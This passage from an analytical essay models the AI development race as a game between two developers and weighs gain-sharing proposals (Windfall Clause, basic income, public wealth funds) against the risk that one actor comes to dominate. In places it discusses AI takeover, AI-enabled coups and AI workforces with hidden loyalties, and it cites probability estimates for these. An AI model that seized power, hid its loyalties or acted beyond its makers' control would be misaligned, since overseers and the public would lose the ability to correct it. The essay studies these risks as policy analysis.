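| 30% | 50.1 | 26.9 | No level is enough |
| 35% | 47.2 | 29.8 | 96% |
| 40% | 44.3 | 32.7 | 60% |
| 45% | 41.4 | 35.6 | 24% |
| 50% | 38.5 | 38.5 | No confidence necessary |

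Splitting the gains 70 to 30 reduces the temptation to hurry from 20 to 2.6 but does not remove it. Between the thresholds, each extra point of the loser's share lowers the necessary confidence by about seven points, so a larger share for the loser can partly make up for a lack of trust.

A share of the gains gives a developer that expects to come second a reason to avoid a disaster. Without a share, it is no worse off after a disaster than after losing, so it may as well gamble. With a 40 percent share, it loses that 40 percent if the winner's system fails.

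The thresholds depend on how likely a Fast winner is to cause a disaster. If the probability were 40 percent instead of 25, a loser's share of about 15 percent would be enough to keep developers careful. If it were 10 percent, the share would have to be about 47 percent. A developer who thinks the danger is small therefore needs a much larger loser's share to stay careful than one who is worried.

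Sharing the gains also strengthens the effect of fear. With no share, each developer had to lose 111 in a disaster, beyond the lost prize, before care could last. With a 30 percent share, about 14 is enough. The loss that would make a developer Careful even against a Fast rival falls from 1,400 to 530.

### Whom the proposals would pay

Most real proposals would pay the public, which changes the example much less. Suppose the winner gives 40 percent of the prize to charity and the loser still gets nothing. Every payoff falls by 40 percent. A developer facing a Careful rival expects 40.5 from being Fast and 28.5 from being Careful, so both developers still choose Fast.

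A gift to the public can still help if developers would lose more than just the prize in a disaster, because a smaller prize gives them less reason to take risks. With the 40 percent gift, the extra loss needed to keep them careful falls from 111 to 67. A plain tax on the winner would have the same effect.

| Proposal | What it shares | With whom | When | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
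| Windfall Clause | Part of any extremely large AI profit | Humanity at large | After a breakthrough, under a contract signed earlier | No major developer appears to have signed one |
| Basic income | Cash | Every adult in a country | In most AI plans, once profits can fund it | Trials, but no country pays enough to live on |
| Public wealth fund | Shares in AI companies, or their returns | One country's citizens | When companies or lawmakers hand over shares | A company proposal and a bill, neither binding |
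| Predistribution | Skills, computing power, ownership | The public, ideally worldwide | Before AI transforms the economy | Only in pieces, such as savings accounts for children |
| Tax on extreme wealth | Large fortunes | People below a set income | As soon as a government enacts it | A few European countries tax wealth, but the United States has no federal wealth tax |

### The Windfall Clause

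In a Windfall Clause, an AI company promises in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes rates that rise, as in an income tax, with the company's profits as a share of the world's total economic output. The company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

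In their illustration, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes about $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. Even if the losing developer received all of it, that would be far less than the 34.5 percent in the example. At their rates, the company would have to earn about a fifth of world output to owe that share.

The modest rates make the clause easier for companies to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing would cost a company with a 1 percent chance of such profits about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They designed the clause mainly to help people who lose their jobs and to limit inequality, and it can do that without slowing AI development.

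*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a much larger donation pledge to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and lets companies care about the good that the donations do. The pledge makes losing less bad for a company that values the donations, because a rival's victory also pays for things it wants, but it doesn't change the safety level of a company that puts no value on them.

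In that model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If both companies value a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar they keep, the formulas of Bova and colleagues imply that a binding pledge to donate about 80 percent of the prize would let the leader take every precaution, because the runner-up would no longer gain by overtaking it. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.3 to about 0.68, even though it would give most of the prize away.

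Bova and colleagues also find that companies gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous. With two companies and a moderate weight on skill, they benefit from pledging the whole prize before anyone knows who is ahead if they value donated money at least about 60 percent as much as their own. That threshold drops to about 30 percent if the winner would otherwise take everything.

Even 30 percent seems high for a pension fund that holds AI shares, though perhaps not for a founder who already plans to give his fortune away. The pledge also takes effect only if every competitor signs. This means no company has to pay alone, but a single holdout, perhaps in another country, can block it.

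OpenAI came closest to adopting something similar with its old cap on investors' profits. But it promised rivals nothing under the cap, which it dropped in 2025.

### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates when AI profits could pay every American adult $12,000 a year, which would cost about 11 percent of GDP. He assumes that AI creates no new jobs and that the government collects about 14.5 percent of the profits, close to the current effective corporate tax rate. He finds that AI must be five to six times as productive as existing automation. He estimates that AI would reach this level around 2028 if its productivity doubles every year, and around 2052 if it doubles every ten years.

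This result fails a simple check. In Nayebi's calculation, running costs take about half of gross profits, so the government receives only about 7 percent of gross profits. Even if the owners of AI received the entire national income, the government would collect about 7 percent of GDP, while the payments would cost 11 percent. The government could cover the payments if it took a third of profits after running costs, which Nayebi estimates would reduce the necessary productivity to about three times the existing level. But gross profits would then have to reach about two thirds of GDP.

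He also finds that a few dominant companies earn larger profits than many competing ones, so concentration makes a basic income easier to fund. A government whose voters lived on AI profits would therefore have a reason to protect the dominant companies, and perhaps to let them rush AI development.

A basic income would barely increase the rival's share of the gains, because the founder of the second-placed laboratory would receive the same $12,000 a year as everybody else. It could still affect the race through the taxes that pay for it, which would shrink the prize, or through public attitudes to risk, though the evidence for the latter is weak.

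No country pays all its adults an unconditional income large enough to live on. Alaska comes closest to the idea of paying citizens from shared wealth. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the 2025 payment was $1,000.

### A public wealth fund

A public wealth fund would give citizens a stake in AI companies. OpenAI suggested one in an April 2026 paper that also proposed higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and a tax on companies' AI earnings, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI's page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and they don't commit the company to anything. OpenAI has since awarded grants to 14 independent projects on related policies, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

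Sam Altman offered the Trump administration equity in 2025. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor he had in mind a mix of Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts the federal government now offers children. In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a 5 percent stake for the government, and wanted other AI companies to give a similar amount. These talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

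Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he filed in June, would take 50 percent of the voting shares of American AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports that his office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value a 5 percent stake in six large companies at about $800 billion. At the same payout rate, that stake would pay each American about $115 a year.

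Altman's plan would leave the race much as it is. OpenAI's owners would give up 5 percent of their gains if they won, and they would still get nothing if Anthropic won. Sanders's bill could do more because it would transfer votes to the government, which Fortune (2026) reports could use them to block decisions that might harm Americans.

A fund with equal stakes in both developers in the example would do equally well whichever of them won. Its return would depend on their expected total payoff, which is 95 if both are Careful, 77 if only one is and 75 if neither is. A fund with enough votes would therefore make both take care, even without any pledge to the loser. With half the votes, it might be able to stop a reckless release, but not necessarily decide how a company spends its money. It would also have no say over a foreign rival.

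Public ownership could just as easily encourage haste. Axios notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. Citizens might also like rapid development more if it paid them. Trump seems to expect this, since Semafor quotes him as saying that if Americans benefit from AI "they're going to like it better".

The US government already owns shares in many companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The stakes include about a tenth of Intel. A Cato analyst compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. The talks with OpenAI do not appear to have produced a deal. When *Time* asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to *Donald Trump Says US Government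 Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* on CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site.

### Spreading ownership early

Predistribution means spreading skills and property before inequality appears, so there is less to correct later. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, prefer it to basic income and the Windfall Clause because they fear that by the time those schemes begin, the owners of AI may be able to avoid paying. They cite the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education and help with buying homes and starting businesses.

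Proposals for sharing the gains from AI include training, cheaper access to AI tools in poor countries, a basic allowance of computing power, and funds that give citizens shares. Under one proposal, a trucking company could contribute equity in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and the displaced drivers would receive some of it.

These measures would help people who have no part in the race, but few would change what its losers receive. An allowance of computing power might make the race worse if it created serious new competitors, though a household's allowance would be much too small to train a frontier model. With broad ownership, more people would own a little of every AI company and not mind which one wins, but they would not be running the companies.

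Governments have adopted parts of this programme for other reasons. Norway invests its oil revenue for the whole population and taxes oil companies at 78 percent, as Huang and Manning point out. Trump Accounts, which are established in law, put children's savings into funds that track American shares, including those of several large AI companies, though the sums are tiny compared with a founder's stake.

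The economist Kaushik Basu argues in Mint for a special tax on the fortunes of the super-rich, to be given to people below a certain income. He accepts that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, but he worries mainly about power. He thinks a handful of very rich people using AI to end democracy is a more realistic danger than AI agents turning on their makers.

Losing founders would get none of the benefits of his tax, because none of them would be poor. The tax could still narrow the gap between winner and loser if the rate rose steeply with wealth. If the winner ended up with $1 trillion and the loser with $100 billion, a 90 percent tax on everything above $100 billion would leave the winner with $190 billion, less than twice as much as the loser. But the tax would have to cover the winner's future gains, so a single levy on today's fortunes would do little.

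Mint also published Basu's view that rivalry can restrain countries. He notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while nobody else had them, and suggests that rivalry may restrain the use of AI too. Deterrence can discourage a government from using a weapon, but it doesn't help much with a system that its own makers fail to control. So his argument better supports rivalry as a safeguard against a single dominant state than against an unaligned superintelligence.

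### Paying the rival

The example calls for paying the developer that comes second, and none of these proposals does that. Companies could arrange it by exchanging shares. If two developers each owned 40 percent of the other, losing would be much easier to bear, and each would have a financial interest in the other's safety.

Some companies already own part of a competitor. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured that year. But Anthropic does not own a matching share of Google. In the example, a one-way stake must reach about 53 percent before its holder does best by choosing Careful when its rival does. The stake does not make the other developer more careful.

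Large exchanges of shares would raise problems under competition law, since companies that own each other have less reason to offer customers low prices. They would also be hard to defend to voters who want AI to benefit everyone, because they would protect OpenAI's shareholders if Anthropic won, or the reverse. The exchanges would reduce the kind of inequality that drives the race, but the people on both sides of it are already rich. A basic income would help the poor far more, though it would do far less to slow the developers.

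### Sharing between states

Sharing with a rival is easier to justify when the rival is a country with more than a billion people. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give three reasons why everyone should get some of the benefit:

- Everyone bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to a disaster, so she deserves some compensation if things go well.
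- Nobody knows who will build the first superintelligence. Most people would gain more from a guaranteed small share than from a slight chance of enormous wealth, so it makes sense to insure each other now.
- Generosity would be cheap. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would give everyone $40,000 a year.

A state guaranteed a share of the gains has less to fear from losing, so it has less reason to hurry or to attack. Bostrom and colleagues include avoiding chaos and conflict among their aims, but they do not say directly that sharing would reduce conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues do make this connection, writing that international distribution "could diminish adversarial international competition" for the benefits of AI.

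Under the insurance argument, a small share might be enough. The 34.5 percent in the example measures how much the loser values the prize, and people usually value their first billion more than their hundredth. Suppose that two founders each have $1 billion, race for $1 trillion, and value each doubling of their fortune equally. If the loser receives 5 percent of the prize, his fortune doubles almost six times and the winner's almost ten times. The loser then gets about 57 percent as much satisfaction as the winner, just above the 53 percent at which care can last. A founder who mainly wants to come first would not be satisfied with so small a share.

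Insurance is easiest to arrange while nobody knows who will win, which is a reason to negotiate early. Bova and colleagues find that a late agreement is often possible too, because a leader who shares the prize can be careful without being overtaken. In the most dangerous races, though, companies accept an early agreement more readily than a late one.

Altman's fund and Sanders's would pay Americans, so neither would provide this insurance to China or any other country. A Windfall Clause could pay people anywhere, but a government may care less about lost income than about what a rival's superintelligence could do to its army. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that people want security as well as money, and they propose keeping power fairly widely distributed. They say most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten people's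 lives. A state that fears domination might therefore value a right to inspect the winner's system, or to veto some of its uses, more than a share of the profits. A copy of the system would protect that state even more, but then another government could lose control of a superintelligence.

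## Why sharing the gains may not stop one dominant actor

The main objection to sharing the gains is that others may eventually be unable to make the winner keep its promises. A right to inspect its system or collect a share of its profits would then be worthless. The objection rests on three claims: one actor with a decisive lead is enough for a bad outcome, spreading income does not change who can build a superintelligence, and an actor with such a lead can ignore its promises.

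### How a lead could grow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would allow world domination, from a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The advantage does not always produce a singleton, because the actor who has it might choose not to use it. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since that agency could be a world government that voters could dismiss. It could also be a dictator or an AI system that nobody could switch off.

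The same lead in time gives a bigger advantage when the technology improves faster. If developer B is always six months behind developer A and capability doubles every year, A stays about 1.4 times as capable as B. If AI systems take over the research and capability starts to double every month, the same six months make A 64 times as capable. Bostrom therefore thought that two projects were unlikely to go through an intelligence explosion at the same time if it took days or weeks, but might well do so if it took many years.

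A could then use its lead to stop B from catching up, for example by breaking into B's data centres and damaging its research. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, discusses the advantages that very capable AI systems might have over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and designing new weapons. He is worried about AI systems seizing power for themselves, but a government or company with sole command of such systems would have the same advantages. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects people who gained power this way to use AI to entrench themselves, so the harm could last a very long time.

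The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take control of the world. Bostrom argued that human leaders in such a position hold back partly because they dislike risk, are unsure of the result and depend on many other people. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons to hold back.

### Why a lead might not last

Leads in AI have so far been short. The computer scientist and investor Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. He thinks that competition among several companies makes a monopoly much less likely, and that models anyone can download reduce the risk further. DeepSeek's cheap V3 model, which came close to the best American systems, supports his view. But it is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, when rivals would have less time to copy each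 advance.

Theft could shorten a lead even when imitation is hard. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from American companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the FBI has arrested an alleged spy whom OpenAI discovered in October. But a thief who keeps one company from dominating also puts a dangerous system in the hands of someone who has made no promises.

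Physical work takes time too. An AI that designed a better missile in an afternoon would still need a factory, raw materials and tests. Hacking and persuasion need much less equipment, so this delay protects a country's territory better than its computer networks or elections.

Finally, weak states can retaliate. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an attack on it very dangerous. To dominate such a state, an actor would have to disable its weapons, intercept them or persuade its leaders not to use them. A modest lead would not be enough for that, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence could do it.

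These obstacles make a sudden takeover by one company less likely. They offer less protection against a large state, which already has factories and an army, and they weaken as AI progress speeds up. None of them depends on how people share income, so even a very equal world could lack them.

### What only the winner has

Even if the money is split equally, the winner still decides what the system does, whom it serves and perhaps whether anyone else may build one. In the two-developer example, splitting the prize equally made Careful the better choice whatever the rival did. That result changes if developers value control as well as money.

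Let K be the value a developer places on control, on the scale where the prize is worth 100. A developer gains K only if it wins and its system causes no disaster, so its expected payoff rises by K times the chance that both happen.

| A's choice | B's choice | Chance that A wins without a disaster | A's payoff with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5% | 47.5 + 0.475K |
| Fast | Careful | 67.5% | 38.5 + 0.675K |
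| Careful | Fast | 9.5% | 38.5 + 0.095K |
| Fast | Fast | 37.5% | 37.5 + 0.375K |

If B is Fast, A does better by being Careful only if 38.5 + 0.095K is greater than 37.5 + 0.375K. This requires 0.28K to be less than 1, so K must be below about 3.6.

If B is Careful, A does better by also being Careful only when 47.5 + 0.475K is greater than 38.5 + 0.675K, which means K must be below 45. When K is above 45, each developer does better by being Fast whatever the other does, so they face the same dilemma as before they shared the gains.

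When K is between 3.6 and 45, the result depends on how much the developers trust each other to be Careful. When K is 20, a developer should be Careful if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to be Careful. When K is 40, that threshold rises to 91 percent.

Money can make up for some of this. Mutual care lasts only if the loser receives at least 34.5 percent of everything the winner gains, including control. With K at 45 and a prize of 100, the winner gains 145 in all, so the loser must receive half the prize. A larger payment would allow for a larger K, but once K passes 190, nearly twice the prize, the developers would hurry even if the winner had to give the loser all the money.

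Nobody can measure K for a real company. It can be high without any lust for power, because a developer that believes its rivals would misuse a superintelligence has a respectable reason to value control very highly. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it says the world is less safe if a careful company falls behind.

Sharing money could even make it easier for a few people to keep control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, describes an America in which candidates win elections by offering the best material benefits. Voters go along because they are getting rich, while a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and what the public gets to hear. However high household incomes were, Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* would still count this as extreme concentration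 if most people had lost their power and that loss had become entrenched.

Wealth can still bring some control, though. In November, Californians rejected a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires after its opponents spent $378 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (2026). If private fortunes were smaller, fewer people could pay for such a campaign. Spreading wealth would therefore limit one way of gaining power, but it would do little to weaken a government or company that had a superintelligence.

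### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a promise would help everyone, but nobody believes it because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. A promise to share the prize has this problem in a severe form, because no court could force a dominant winner to keep it.

A pledge to share the gains does less to encourage care if developers doubt that the winner will keep it. Suppose control is worth nothing extra, the pledge is an equal split, and both developers think there is only some chance that the winner will pay. Mutual care can then last only if that chance is at least 69 percent, which gives the loser an expected share of about 34.5 percent. For care to be the best choice whatever the rival does, the chance has to be about 97 percent.

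A developer that secretly planned to keep all the gains would also hurry against an honest, careful rival. Its expected payoff would be 72.25 from being Fast and 71.25 from being Careful, because it loses less by hurrying when it does not intend to share them.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described a similar problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In nineteenth-century Europe, they argued, elites who feared revolution could promise to share their wealth, but the poor had reason to expect them to break the promise once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote was a more believable commitment because it changed who would make later decisions. By this reasoning, a losing developer or state should prefer a lasting say over the winner's system to a promise of money.

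Current agreements give outsiders very little of that kind of say. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the White House accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The signatories could break it today, even without a superintelligence.

Powerful people have usually had to keep some promises because they needed others to carry out their orders. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, notes that no dictator can rule alone. Dictators need police officers, censors and officials, who may steal, leak or plot against them, so they often choose loyal people over able ones and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help autocrats watch these subordinates more closely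 or replace them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, also warn of AI workforces that are loyal only to an institution's leaders, or that have secret loyalties nobody else can easily detect. A winner with such a workforce could break its pledge to share the gains without any employee's help.

A pledge among American companies to share the gains would not bind every possible winner. It would not cover a company in a country outside the agreement, a government that seizes the winning laboratory, or a thief with a copy of the laboratory's model.

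An unaligned superintelligence would be the hardest winner to hold to a promise to share the gains. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *The Problem* that a superintelligence would very probably pursue its own goals, and that these would probably be the wrong ones. If they are right, any agreement its makers had signed, however fair, would make no difference once it existed. A pledge can help only before then, by making such a system less likely.

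### An estimate of the danger

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a Forethought newsletter post from November, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

The 23 percent figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. It therefore leaves out unaligned superintelligence. Someone who put the chance of both assumptions holding at 60 percent would get an unconditional figure of about 14 percent. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 percent if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His figure can't be added to the 23 percent because it depends on different conditions.

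Most of the risk that nonplus describes involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which only company leaders take control add up to about 8 percent, a little over a third of the total risk. These routes are less likely because the government of the company's home country would probably notice its growing power and could step in.

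If this ranking is right, taxes may not prevent domination. They reduce what company owners keep, but a head of government is in charge of collecting them. Senator Sanders's proposed fund might restrain a reckless founder, but its votes could also make it easier for a president to team up with a company. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei told CBS he worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

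The numbers from nonplus are very uncertain. They are wide ranges that mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates. Small changes to such inputs can change the result a lot. If a route to power had four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole route would have about a 6 percent chance. At 60 percent per step it would be 13 percent, and at 40 percent less than 3. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it rests on an argument about who could stop whom, which readers can check.

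### What sharing can do before anyone wins

If rivals believe a pledge to share the gains and so take more care, the extra care helps even if the winner later keeps all the money. Breaking the pledge would be unjust to the losers but much better for them than a disaster. Rivals who foresee the betrayal will be harder to persuade, but they don't need to trust the pledge completely for it to make them more careful.

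Sharing can also help when it is too weak to work on its own. With K at 60, an equal split does not stop the two developers from hurrying. But suppose each would also lose something in a disaster beyond its chance of winning. That extra loss would have to reach about 178 before mutual care could last without sharing, but only about 17 with an equal split. A developer that was moderately afraid of a disaster would therefore hurry without sharing, but might take care with an equal split.

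The same is true of the odds of domination. A measure that cut the chance from 23 percent to 20 would still fail in most cases where domination was going to happen, but it would be very valuable if domination were as lasting as people fear. The winner's power to ignore its promises is a good reason not to count on a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the effort is wasted.

If developers exchange shares before the outcome is known, they avoid part of the commitment problem because they do not have to trust the winner to pay them later. A dominant winner could still refuse to recognise the shares. The economist Mariana Mazzucato makes a related case for predistribution in The Jakarta Post, arguing that by the time governments try to tax a fortune, "the money has lawyers". A dominant actor would be even harder to tax.

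Some of these decisions can't wait for better advice from AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people cannot always leave the challenges of a fast transition, including AI-enabled autocracy, to future AI systems. An agreement between rivals, for example, would come too late after one of them had won.

### Limits on capacity

Computing power, unlike cash, can be spread in a way that stops anyone from building a superintelligence alone. If six allied states each held a sixth of the available advanced chips, and a training run needed four sixths of them, no state could go ahead alone, and any three could block the run by refusing to take part. Giving a newcomer enough chips to compete would instead add another competitor to the race.

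The arrangement would weaken as algorithms improved. If the number of chips needed for the run halved every year, two states together would have enough after one year, and one state alone would after two. Limits on computing power could delay this, but the states would have to keep tightening them.

Wiblin thinks Congress probably has majorities in both parties for limits of this kind, such as stronger controls on chip exports to China and action against chip smuggling, and perhaps for kill switches and mandatory incident reports. But export controls can also widen the American lead, so on their own they would make an American company or president more likely to dominate. Wiblin argues for them on the grounds that they would strengthen America's position in negotiating a treaty.

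Trump opposes binding AI regulation, so a stronger law would have to overcome his veto. That takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. According to Wiblin, Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

Oversight can also limit capacity if overseers warn others before a lead becomes decisive. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to help pace development, and that it will allow some form of embedded outside evaluators. An evaluator inside a laboratory could notice the company pulling far ahead, but that would help only if the evaluator could tell a body with the power to act, and if that body acted in time.

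In *We Did Warn You*, the satirical blogger therandomarchivist writes that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing that developers agree to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Such a cap would directly address the problem of a dominant actor, since no one would own a system far beyond everyone else's. The blogger imagines the major powers agreeing to the cap in public and breaking it in secret, which is the same commitment problem. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a project of this size is hard to hide, inspectors might notice the breach in time, whereas a broken promise to share money would come to light only after the race was over.

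AI systems could refuse to help anyone seize power, as reluctant officials have sometimes done. They could, for example, refuse to falsify an election or hide weapons from inspectors. The systems would have to be aligned, however, and outsiders would need a way to check that their makers had not given them a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several actors the power to prevent a coup.

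### Whether one dominant actor is always worse

Some people who study the danger have preferred domination by one actor, which the objection treats as the bad outcome, to continued competition. Bostrom argued in 2004 that only an authority above all the competitors could stop competition from eroding what people value. A dominant developer with aligned AI and no close rival could also take its time over the next system, while two equal rivals might rush.

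The choice between a race and a single dominant developer depends on how bad rule by a small group would be. Give a good future a value of 100, extinction a value of 0 and permanent rule by a few people a value of T. Suppose a race among several developers ends in extinction 30 percent of the time and otherwise turns out well, which makes it worth 70. Suppose a single dominant developer causes extinction only 10 percent of the time but otherwise rules permanently, which makes it worth 0.9T. The single developer is then better only if T is above about 78, which would require a fairly benevolent ruler. If the race carried Christiano's 50 percent risk instead, the threshold would fall to about 56.

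These figures are made up, but they show what people disagree about. Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction will never accept a dominant actor, while anyone who expects a race to end in extinction will accept quite a bad one.

Naam prefers many AI systems in many hands. He thinks defenders of hospitals and power grids need access to good AI, and that developers should use their systems to check one another's. He says he would change his mind if he had good reason to believe that one AI model on its own could pose a real risk of extinction. The argument about a race to superintelligence assumes that such a model is possible, so his case for many systems is strongest for AI less capable than that.

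Concentrated power would also leave fewer moral outlooks to shape the future. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* discusses both the costs and the benefits of having many outlooks. One benefit it lists is that people with different values can trade, each giving way on what matters less to them. A single ruler with mistaken values would have nobody to trade with or to correct him. Rivals can correct each other's ordinary mistakes, but not the release of an unaligned superintelligence.

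A dominant actor that was itself an aligned AI would raise a different objection. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi opposes plans to let AI systems take charge, but he thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. Amodei, whom he quotes, rejects government by AI for the same reason he rejects autocracy, which is that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, even if an autocrat would decide better. That is a strong reason not to choose such a ruler, but it doesn't explain how people would keep control of systems far more capable than they are.

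A singleton that answered to many people would be easier to accept than any of these. Amodei told CBS he would prefer some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments. Obsolete counters that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all, and that the companies have already decided this for everyone. Amodei thinks joint governance would take years, but it would have to be in place before anyone had a decisive lead in order to restrain a dominant actor.
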